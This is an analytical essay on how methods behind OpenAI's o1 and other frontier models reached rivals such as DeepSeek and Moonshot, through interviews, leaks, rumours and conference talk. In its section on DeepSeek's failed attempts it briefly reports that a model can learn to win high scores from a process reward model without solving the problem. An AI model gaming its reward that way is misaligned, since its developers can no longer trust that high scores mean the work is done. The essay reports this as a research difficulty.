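No single remark established how o1 worked, so outsiders collected them. Yuxuan Tong kept a public page of details about the model, drawn mainly from first-hand material such as OpenAI's posts and papers by people who had worked on it, and grouped them by question. For example, under the question of how a model learns to refine its own work, Tong put OpenAI's sentences about recognising mistakes next to its explanation that the model discards its reasoning text after answering.

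Putting remarks side by side made them easier to check against one another, but it also preserved ambiguous ones. Tong's page includes a statement that o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper version, could "explore more thought chains" than o1-preview. Readers who already suspected search would take the chains to be parallel branches, while others would assume that a cheaper model can think more for the same money. It is hard to know whether anyone at OpenAI had considered the difference.

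Translation could lose a hint. A Japanese blogger translated the Sequoia podcast from an English transcript that had turned "Monte Carlo tree search" into "multicollege research". *【動画翻訳】OpenAIの研究者によるo1やLLMに対するディスカッションの翻訳*, which dates the podcast to 2 October 2024, therefore describes AlphaGo as spending its thinking time on research by a large number of people. Its readers missed Brown's comment about tree search, one of the most useful in the interview. The blogger published the translation only after OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, so it can't have misled many competitors, and DeepSeek and Moonshot presumably had staff who could follow the original.

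Rush's lecture did the most to organise the evidence. It named four candidate explanations, so people could say which remark counted against which. For instance, the claim that backtracking had emerged by itself was a reason to doubt any recipe that deliberately built it in. Rush, a specialist who had gone through OpenAI's public statements line by line, still leaned towards some form of process reward rather than the recipe that DeepSeek and Moonshot would publish in January.

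### Wrong turns

Lambert had made a similar inference in his first article on o1. He took OpenAI's announcement and its employees' public remarks at face value and concluded that o1 used process rewards during training and a shallow form of search when answering. On this theory, a verifier chose each step from several candidates. By early December he had changed his mind, and he argued in Interconnects that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning with no step rewards and no tree search.

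Much of the confusion came from OpenAI's plot of test-time compute. It showed accuracy against the computing power spent on each answer, so readers assumed that OpenAI could set that amount, most obviously through a search with an adjustable number of branches. Lambert realised that OpenAI could have made the plot without such control. If a model answers the same questions many times, some answers will be longer and so use more computing power. Grouping the answers by length and calculating each group's accuracy gives a curve of accuracy against computing power, even though the model never searches.

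Lambert found another reason in his own laboratory's work. While building a model called Tülu 3, his team had trained it with rewards for correct final answers only, and let the training run well past the point where it was useful. The model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. This behaviour looked like o1's, but came from a far simpler method than the one he had attributed to OpenAI. This evidence probably deserved more weight than any interview, because Lambert could inspect the whole experiment.

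Lambert's new theory was still more complicated than it needed to be. He supposed that when a chain of thought reached a wrong answer, OpenAI used another language model to find the error and write a better continuation. DeepSeek later trained its first reasoning model without this step, but o1 may have used it, since OpenAI has never published its recipe.

The word "psyop" in Lambert's title implies that OpenAI misled people on purpose. He had some reason to suspect this, because press leaks before the launch had linked a project called Q* to self-play, the method AlphaZero used, and people knew that Brown led work on search at OpenAI. But by 2 October Brown, one of the company's best-known researchers, was saying publicly that AlphaGo's search was too specialised, which would have undermined any disinformation campaign. More likely, outsiders read too much into a few true statements because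 AlphaGo was the best-known example of a machine that thinks before it acts. Sequoia's introduction to the podcast made the same comparison, describing o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning".

Other groups built on the search theory. In October 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an attempt to replicate o1. A model generated a tree of reasoning steps, and a reward model scored them. The team then turned routes through the tree, including mistakes, into long training texts. In December, researchers at Fudan University published a roadmap for reproducing o1 that listed search as one of four essential components, along with a well-prepared starting model, reward design and learning. A month later, DeepSeek and Moonshot reported doing without search software, which a small group following the Fudan roadmap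 could have spent months working on.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot built

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 a few hours later, as Labenz noted that week in *Emergency Pod*. DeepSeek's report also describes a second model, R1-Zero. To make it, the company trained its base language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning, without first training it on examples of reasoning. It used two simple rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to stop and reconsider its work, much as Brown had described.

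R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, which Lambert described in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. The first stage, which DeepSeek called a cold start, trained the base model on a small set of long, readable chains of thought. The later stages alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on selected examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

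The R1 report also has a section on failed attempts, which describes three difficulties DeepSeek had with process reward models. The first is defining a single step in a general argument. The second is judging whether a step is right, since automatic judgements were unreliable and human ones were too slow to collect in bulk. The third is that a model can learn to get high scores from the reward model without solving the problem, so the reward model has to be retrained repeatedly.

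DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. A sentence can continue in far more ways than the few dozen moves a chess position allows, so the team limited the number of branches at each point, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one. It concluded that tree search could improve a finished model's answers, but that using it to make a model repeatedly improve itself remained a major challenge. DeepSeek added that its failures didn't prove either method unworkable.

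Moonshot arrived at a similar method. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described a simple reinforcement learning framework without Monte Carlo tree search, process reward models or value functions (models that predict how well a partial attempt will turn out). The model scored 77.5 on AIME. The researchers named long context, the ability to read and write very long texts, as one of the key ingredients. According to Lambert, OpenAI had also stressed that advances in long context made this type of model possible.

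Both recipes fit the hints well. A follower who had believed Brown and Parascandolo in early October would have started in the right direction.

DeepSeek's researchers may not have believed OpenAI's. DeepSeek tested both process rewards and tree search, although the podcast had made it less likely that OpenAI used either. Perhaps it ran those tests before OpenAI's researchers had said anything, or perhaps it had enough computing power to test several methods at once and saw no reason to rely on an interview. Either way, the hints didn't save DeepSeek time by sparing it the failed experiments, as they would under the search model, though they may have helped it decide when to give up on them.

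### Other ways they could have got there

The dates limit what the talks and interviews can have contributed.

| Date | Event | Days after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 | 0 |
| 2 October 2024 | Sequoia podcast appears | 20 |
| 3 October 2024 | OpenAI forum talk | 21 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 25 November 2024 | Date on the notes of Chen's talk | 74 |
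| Early December 2024 | Lambert abandons the search theory | about 83 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

R1-Lite-Preview was an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the company said it performed about as well as o1-preview on AIME. It came out 49 days after the podcast, which is very little time to collect problems, write training software and complete a large run, so DeepSeek had probably done most of this work already. If Brown's remarks had any effect, they influenced a project already under way. Chen's talk and Lambert's reversal probably came too late to affect DeepSeek's choice of method, although they could have helped slower groups. Moonshot had also moved early. When o1 was still new, Jiang reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot* on a version of its chatbot that the company promoted as able to "think and reflect".

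DeepSeek's earlier work makes independent discovery plausible. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on teaching language models mathematics by reinforcement learning, which introduced the algorithm it later used for R1. In those experiments, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding only final answers, but DeepSeek changed its mind over the next year. OpenAI's hints may have prompted the change, but the failures described in the R1 report are a more natural explanation, since engineers generally trust their own training runs over a competitor's interview.

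The whole field may also have become ready to build reasoning models at about the same time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from a course by Lambert, calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication" and cites several sources for the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning only became viable with base models from about 2024 onwards. Earlier models got too few hard problems right to learn much from their successes. If that is correct, a laboratory with a good enough base model could get an old, simple idea to work even without hints. This would explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at such similar recipes, though their access to the same podcast could also explain it.

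Both companies could also study working models. OpenAI's sample chains of thought showed the behaviour to aim for, and from 20 November R1-Lite-Preview displayed its full reasoning to every user, including Moonshot's staff. DeepSeek produced some of the training examples for R1's cold start by giving a model a long chain of thought to imitate. OpenAI's published chains would have been suitable for this, though DeepSeek's report doesn't identify the ones it used.

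A follower's AIME score is weak evidence by itself that the follower had worked out how OpenAI trained o1, because the score may come from distillation. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that it had fine-tuned an existing model on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1, and that the result beat o1-preview on AIME. The team also complained that, in the rush to claim replications, groups were putting quick performance gains ahead of openness about technique.

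After R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation may explain some of R1's polish, but it is a poor explanation for R1-Zero, which learned from rewards alone. DeepSeek says the base model's training text ends in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. Within weeks of R1's release, outside groups had used the same kind of reward to get small models to check and revise their own work, so the recipe works as DeepSeek described.

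In a post on X on 28 January 2025, Chen congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This was a valuable hint for every other laboratory, because a senior OpenAI researcher was in effect endorsing a recipe that anyone could now download. The post is weaker evidence of how DeepSeek found those ideas, since Chen could compare the published recipe with OpenAI's own but had no obvious way of knowing which interviews DeepSeek's researchers had listened to.

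## Other traceable disclosures and what came of them

Nobody has shown that DeepSeek or Moonshot acted on what OpenAI's researchers said about o1. Nor has anyone shown that other labs acted on most of the other disclosures that outsiders can trace to a date and a speaker. The main exception is from September 2026, when OpenAI itself started a large project after hearing a rumour.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

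The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), posted on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution, but a controversial one.

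Much of the controversy was about how OpenAI came to work on Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, had spent almost a year on related equations, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. On 1 September the company heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Encouraged by the rumour and by a sharp improvement in its internal model, it set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, 88 hours after the first one started.

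Buckmaster gives the same order of events in a statement he published a few hours before the announcement. He asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and the two sides eventually agreed that this was after information about his work had reached the company.

The rumour served as evidence that the problem could be solved, but it was wrong. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", Buckmaster and Alpöge had constructed flows that break down in several related equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They believed they also had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but they had not finished checking it. Neither result would have won the prize. OpenAI acted on a claim that went well beyond their work, and succeeded because its model happened to be able to solve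 the problem.

The rumour could have this effect because people inside OpenAI had underestimated the model. Noam Brown, one of the guests on the o1 podcast, had not expected a Millennium problem to be solved until about 2028, according to a later interview reported by 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. Willison estimated that the text the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost about $15 million at public prices. If OpenAI had put its chance of solving one at 5%, a solution would have had to be worth $300 million to justify the expense. If the rumour raised that estimate to 30%, a solution worth $50 million would have been enough.

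OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the rumour, since the other possible explanation, that it had trained its model on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, is more embarrassing. Buckmaster had asked whether the company had trained the model on the Codex sessions that contained the drafts, and he says he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It considered this unlikely, and pointed out that the proofs differ significantly. Both explanations could be true. The rumour would explain why OpenAI started on 1 September, and the training data might help explain why it finished so quickly.

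OpenAI might have tried the Millennium problems within weeks anyway, since it had a much better model and was looking for ways to demonstrate it. A mathematical result is also quicker to test than an algorithmic insight. Checking the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean took 17 hours, whereas a laboratory that heard a rumour about a rival's training method would need weeks or months of experiments to find out whether its own version worked. Willison compares the case to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had recently observed that the mere rumour of a bug now lets people find it, because they can set agents to look. The pattern probably holds wherever a machine can check an answer quickly. That includes some of the work of building a model, such as making code run faster, but not choosing a training method.

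### GPT-4's architecture

The best-known leak about GPT-4 came from outside OpenAI. In June 2023 George Hotz, who runs the hardware start-up tiny corp, said on the Latent Space podcast that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture of experts with 220 billion parameters in each expert. He did not name a source and admitted he knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says it outlined the design before Hotz did, in January 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI released the model. Its July article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), gave paying subscribers a much fuller account, gathered "from many sources". The technique was already public, since Google researchers had published a mixture of experts for language models in 2017 and one with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. Followers therefore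 learned from the leak which published idea the leading laboratory had chosen, along with a figure for the model's size.

Some of this could be inferred from the product. Patel and Wong pointed out that a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every word fragment, has to read them all from memory each time. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would have to read two trillion bytes per fragment. At about 33 fragments a second, which they considered a comfortable speed for a reader, that is about 67 trillion bytes a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27 trillion. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 cheaply at reading speed on older chips. An outsider could conclude that GPT-4 was either much smaller than people thought or used only some of its parameters for each fragment. The leak indicated the latter.

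In March 2024, a keynote by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly corroborated the rumours by mentioning a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that many people took it to be GPT-4. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, which rounds to the same number. The news site The Decoder named GPT-4 as an example of a mixture of experts in its coverage of Nvidia's new chips. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and may well know GPT-4's size, but it could also have taken the number from the rumours.

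Hotz's total fits better than his details. He said that OpenAI "just train the same model eight times", but in an ordinary mixture of experts, all the parts learn together as one model. Anyone who took the remark literally would have trained eight separate models at great expense without producing an ordinary mixture of experts.

Nobody has shown that a follower used the leak. The French company Mistral released an open mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in December 2023, and DeepSeek adopted the architecture soon afterwards, but both could have learned it from Google's papers. Meta's case is more informative. Its largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, more than a year after Hotz's interview, is dense, and Meta said it had avoided a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Meta's engineers had almost certainly heard the widely repeated rumour about OpenAI's design, but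 they apparently didn't consider OpenAI's choice reason enough to copy it. Meta switched to a mixture of experts only with Llama 4 in 2025.

Hotz and the SemiAnalysis writers agreed that the secret was not worth much. Hotz thought that companies are secretive when they are hiding something unimpressive, and that anyone could spend eight times the money. Patel and Wong thought that OpenAI kept the architecture secret because rivals could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon.

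### The Mathematical Olympiad posts

In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced, that the result came from advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" rather than task-specific methods. The model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

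Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek added the next day that the team had done "very little IMO-specific work" and had used no special framework for evaluation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* later reported that three researchers had worked on the final push for two months, building on the work of OpenAI's other teams.

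The posts helped other labs choose between two published approaches. In 2024 Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level with a system that wrote proofs in Lean, which a computer could check to provide a reliable reward. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade automatically, so it was reasonable to doubt that reinforcement learning would work on them. After July 2025 other labs knew that it could work, but not how OpenAI had graded the proofs.

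Outsiders began trying to answer that question the same day. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) guessed that several agents had worked together, that the project had needed little extra computing power for training, and that OpenAI had a general-purpose verifier able to judge a proof and not just a final answer. Press reports later described such a verifier, a language model that researches and grades another model's answers. None of this was in Wei's post, but a reader who knew the field could infer a verifier from "general-purpose reinforcement learning" by asking what else could supply the reward.

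Google DeepMind could not have used the hint, because it announced its own gold medal two days later, for solving the same five problems, also with proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek had enough time to use it and might have done so. Four months later, in November 2025, it released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model that reached gold-medal level with the help of a second model trained to score proofs, which is close to the method outsiders had guessed. But DeepSeek had been working on mathematical reasoning since before o1, and rewarding final answers doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, so its researchers had reason to build a verifier even without the hint.

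### What OpenAI's staff said about their mathematics results

Nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brown discussed the system behind it in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026). Patel was surprised that 10,000 agents could work together productively. Brown explained that nobody wants to wait three years for a model to finish thinking, and that running many agents at once shortens the wait, much as a founder hires a team. He said this loses some efficiency because no single agent has all the context, and that OpenAI did not have very good science on how it works at such a scale.

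More usefully, according to 许, Brown said that the main reason for the success was a very strong general model, and that using many agents had contributed at most 10%. Anyone planning to reproduce the result by running thousands of copies of a weaker model would learn that this was probably the wrong plan. Having agents confer was an old idea. In the 2023 interview, Hotz had wished that somebody would put ten language models in a room to discuss an answer.

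Brown researches multi-agent systems, so playing them down went against personal interest, which makes the remark more believable. The remark also did OpenAI little harm, because every rival is already trying to build a stronger general model.

OpenAI later released figures that support the remark. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, posted on 6 October, presented a large batch of further results from an internal model, with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on how many problems it had attempted, and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Navier–Stokes project, which ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, could have used up to 880,000 agent-hours. Pro may run several attempts in parallel, but the gap is still very large, so the model evidently did not need many agents for most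 problems, though it may have needed them for the hardest.

OpenAI said its Navier–Stokes work involved 130 billion word fragments of output and 2.7 million messages, from which a rival can also infer how the agents worked together. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each would have written about 13 million fragments, or 41 a second. That is roughly the speed at which commercial models produce text, which suggests that the agents spent little time waiting for one another. Each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes, after writing some 48,000 fragments, the length of a short book. An engineer designing a similar system would learn that the agents mostly worked alone and conferred occasionally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) gave a general audience the number of agents and the hours they ran, so rivals could do most of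 this arithmetic without inside contacts.

On 2 September, before the official statistics came out, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions. If that was right, anyone trying to reproduce the work should have expected to try about fifty problems per solution, and should not have abandoned a model that failed on its first thirty. OpenAI has not confirmed the number.

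### What Moonshot's staff say about their sources

Labs that follow others rarely explain where their ideas came from. Moonshot is a partial exception, because its founder has given interviews and it let an independent writer spend 100 hours in its offices.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, spoke to reporters in November 2024 about K0-math, a reasoning model that the company released 65 days after o1. In the excerpts that KrASIA published, Yang says that Moonshot had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on" and expected it to be a major trend. The short interval makes an early start plausible. Yang was more willing to acknowledge outside influence on business decisions, saying that Moonshot chose to concentrate on a single product partly because of its assessment of the American market. A founder who follows American companies that closely presumably also listens to what their researchers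 say, but Yang did not mention doing so.

Liu (2026), the writer who visited Moonshot, interviewed about thirty employees, most of them under pseudonyms. The outside influence they named was DeepSeek. A member of the algorithm team said that DeepSeek had, in a way, "saved us", because its success in January 2025 had shown that a little-known Chinese start-up could win global respect with a cheap, open and very good model. Moonshot then narrowed its focus to the quality of its own model. DeepSeek influenced Moonshot by proving that such success was possible, and it did so through a published model and report rather than a talk.

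Liu's account also suggests that knowledge can arrive through hiring. The company had just over 300 people, and more than 100 of its recruits in the previous year had come through friends or friends of friends. Some had worked in Silicon Valley. Such recruits can bring tacit knowledge that public interviews leave out.

These accounts probably understate what Moonshot learned from rivals' remarks. Moonshot had reason to look original because it was competing with DeepSeek for staff. At its 2025 annual meeting, recruiters asked what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek. Acknowledging an American source could also invite the accusation of distillation that OpenAI had made against DeepSeek. And Liu had agreed to stay out of meetings that involved trade secrets, where staff would have discussed other companies' methods.

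In Liu's article, however, an engineer recalled that some key parameters stored in the 16-bit format bf16 began to behave dangerously during one large training run, and that the team switched them to the more precise 32-bit format halfway through. DeepSeek had already written in a public report that it kept some sensitive parts of its model in higher precision, so the remark mainly confirmed that the problem occurs elsewhere. The engineer did not identify the parameters, and nobody has said they used the remark, though a team whose own run was becoming unstable could have tried the same fix in an afternoon.

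### Which hints get remembered

These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the hints that later events confirm and forget the rest. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chipmaker Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. If the figure in Nvidia's keynote is right, his number was more than fifty times too high. Like Hotz's claim, it was a secondhand number from a well-connected outsider, but accounts of how the architecture leaked usually start with Hotz.

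Most remarks are too general to be right or wrong. In July 2026, researchers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul asked OpenAI's staff how close the company was to AI that improves itself. According to The Information, Mark Chen replied that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as OpenAI spends on hiring researchers. A rival could estimate a rough budget from this reply but could not learn a method from it.

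Selective recall can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose laboratory staff make 1,000 technical remarks in a year and 20 of them help a competitor, a rate of 2%. If observers later recall all 20 but only 49 of the other 980, the record will contain 69 remarks, and the apparent rate will be 29%.

Private conversations distort the record in the opposite direction, because neither the speaker nor the listener has any reason to mention them afterwards. The Navier–Stokes rumour would also have stayed out of the record if Buckmaster had not complained and OpenAI had not wanted to explain itself. So the public record probably overstates how often a given hint is useful and understates how many useful hints there are, and it doesn't show which error is larger.

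Only one hint in the table was demonstrably used, and it is also the vaguest and least accurate. It is harder to show that someone used a precise hint, because precise hints usually confirm something already in print and the person may have just read the paper.

| Case | Kind of hint | Precision | Accuracy | Demonstrated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, 2023 | Which published idea works, with a figure | High | Design and total size probably right, details doubtful | None; Meta chose a dense model a year later |
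| Olympiad posts, July 2025 | Which published idea works | Low | Probably right | None; DeepSeek later built a proof verifier |
| Moonshot's change of number format, March 2026 | What failed, with the remedy | Medium | Probably right | None |
| Navier–Stokes rumour, September 2026 | Existence proof | Very low | Wrong as stated | Yes, by OpenAI within days |
| Brown on the role of many agents, September 2026 | Which idea matters, with a figure | Medium | Partly supported by OpenAI's October figures | None |

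## What insiders and security experts say leaks in conversation

Private conversations rarely leave a dated record to compare with what a follower did next. Most of the evidence about them is therefore testimony, from people who go to the parties and from security specialists who study how secrets leak.

### Where laboratory staff meet

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is about an hour's drive south. Morris (2023), in *Silicon Valley is old news. Welcome to ‘Cerebral Valley’*, reported that the city's Hayes Valley neighbourhood was earning a new nickname from its AI crowd. Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, described a city where questions about intelligence and consciousness come up in every part of life. A researcher who spends an evening out there will probably end up talking about work.

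Some people in the industry also live together. Longreads (2026) recommended a report by a journalist, Zhou, who stayed in a Silicon Valley house where Mark Zuckerberg once lived. Its five residents included one who was building an AI start-up and another who worked in investment.

Small research evenings mix talks with socialising. The organisers of Frontier City SF's *Frontier AI Research Club*, a gathering for invited researchers at a San Francisco office, allotted 90 minutes to seven talks and 90 to networking. The speakers included a research director from Nvidia and an Oxford doctoral student who had spent time at Google and was working on reinforcement learning for long reasoning tasks. The programme listed no current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Any in the audience had reason to be careful, because the organisers planned to film.

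Worry about AI also brings together people from different organisations. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) covered an October picnic where people from AI start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups discussed how to prevent a catastrophe. A laboratory that kept its staff away from such events would also cut them off from outsiders who work on safety.

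Conferences concentrate these conversations into a few days. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, drew nearly 30,000 in-person and online participants when it met in San Diego in December 2025, according to akkikiki, a blogger who attended. For *Google’s rise, RL mania, and a party boat*, a writer for the newsletter Sources asked attendees what people were talking about and who had given the best party. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, had more than 2,500 registrations for its party. The trading firm G-Research took a very small group of researchers to a three-Michelin-star restaurant. Nathan Lambert, who had puzzled over o1 in his newsletter a year earlier, helped organise a cruise for 200 invited researchers, investors and personalities, and listed "free conversation" among its attractions.

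Some hosts advertised conversation as the attraction. *Live from NeurIPS*, by circecular, quotes an invitation from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that promised "No talks, no slides—just high-signal conversations over food and drinks." The Laude Institute ran a three-day lounge with no stage, where winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sat beside first-year doctoral students and the topics included pretraining and reinforcement learning. Chinese companies also attended. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor with a recruiting booth. It would be normal for recruiters there to ask visitors about their research.

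akkikiki found one-to-one chats more informative than the presentations, and had arranged them simply by answering people who had posted on X that they were happy to meet. But the gossip that attendees described to Sources was mostly about which company was ahead. Lambert said it felt like an export of San Francisco gossip from the previous few weeks, with Google and Anthropic rising at OpenAI's expense. When asked about the most discussed subjects, people named reinforcement learning, robotics and continual learning, which means getting a model to go on learning after its main training. These are whole fields of research, and hearing that one of them is fashionable hardly narrows a follower's search.

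People are unlikely to tell a journalist the best secret they heard at a party, so these answers can't rule out more specific leaks. Guests had a reason to look for them. Brian Wilt, the head of data at Waymo, said the main topic among his friends was how much research, probably unpublished, was happening inside the leading laboratories. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, researchers could question OpenAI's staff directly, but the known result is Mark Chen's remark about spending on Codex.

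### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known claim about party talk in June 2024. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a spy who wanted the AI labs' secrets needed no elaborate operation and could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He also mentioned articles and rumours in San Francisco that supposedly described the labs' advances in detail.

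Aschenbrenner had worked at a leading laboratory and knew these social circles, so he was well placed to hear people talk too freely. But he did not identify any secret he had heard at a party, or anyone who had used one. His account of Chinese companies' recruiting is also secondhand. Friends had told him that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone listed on a Google paper to offer them senior jobs.

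He was most worried about the methods that would follow training larger models on more text, especially reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He thought these secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power, and that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1, an early product of this research, seven months after the essay. He was right that Chinese laboratories would soon have the method, but he had expected them to get it through leaks, and to fall years behind if the American laboratories kept their secrets. DeepSeek's record of its failed experiments suggests that it could have found much of the method without leaks.

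Aschenbrenner also thought the secrets could be protected. He reasoned that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, while more need the basic idea. If that is right, a party guest is much more likely to meet someone who can describe the basic idea than someone who can explain how to implement it.

Aschenbrenner also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which make money from methods that competitors lack. Several people had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a rival, yet these firms keep their edge. He took this as proof that AI laboratories could do the same if they tried. The example also weakens the inference that a secret short enough to say in conversation must already have leaked, since the traders' secrets are just as short. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers,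 unlike traders, had a tradition of publishing their best methods until recently.

Aschenbrenner's historical example shows how much a single fact can matter. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. According to Aschenbrenner, the German project had no published result to correct the error, so it chose heavy water and never recovered. The fact that graphite works is short enough to mention over dinner. But Fermi kept it secret by withholding a paper, so the story is better evidence of how much a fact can matter than of how often people reveal one in conversation.

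The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which gave him a grievance against one of the companies he criticised. He later built a $1.5 billion hedge fund on the essay's ideas, according to Goldman's profile in Fortune (2025). The fund gives him a financial reason to persuade people that AI will be enormously important, but little reason to exaggerate what people say at parties. His language probably owes more to the chapter's purpose, which was to frighten the American government into protecting the laboratories. The chapter had limited success. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

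### Witnesses who are really talking about theft

Other people who call the laboratories leaky often mean theft rather than conversation. Aschenbrenner quotes Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm that sent the "high-signal" invitation, as assuming that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Andreessen, who said this was his own assumption, described bribed cleaners who plug devices into laptops.

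Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises American federal agencies on AI. They had met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories for an investigation coordinated with the State Department, which said the assessment did not necessarily represent its views. They told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and Edouard Harris said that others were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis". Neither brother mentioned parties in the interview. Their company stands to gain business when officials take AI risk seriously. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

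If attackers can copy a laboratory's files, conversation matters less, because files contain the details that talk leaves out. Evidence of lax computer security therefore suggests a rival explanation for followers' progress, and doesn't strengthen the case that hints at parties are responsible.

### Doubts about what talk is worth

Laboratory staff have seldom argued in public that loose talk is harmless, perhaps because it would sound careless. The closest an insider came to scepticism was a remark by an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon. Roon told Sources that "you can learn more from twitter than from literally being there", referring to the conference. Roon uses Twitter enthusiastically, and had found the conference overwhelming and tried to avoid most of the parties. The remark was about keeping up with the field in general. If it also applies to laboratories' methods, it suggests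 that public posts matter more than private talk, not that informal disclosure as a whole is unimportant.

The Harrises reported a more reasoned form of the doubt. An insider told them that a laboratory's security official was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had yet appeared. The brothers objected that state-backed thieves were unlikely to advertise what they had stolen. This objection is good for spies but weaker for companies, which need customers and staff and usually release their best models as soon as they can. In June 2024 the lack of a matching Chinese model was therefore some evidence that nothing very useful had leaked, or that nobody had yet managed to build on it. That argument no longer held after DeepSeek's release the following January.

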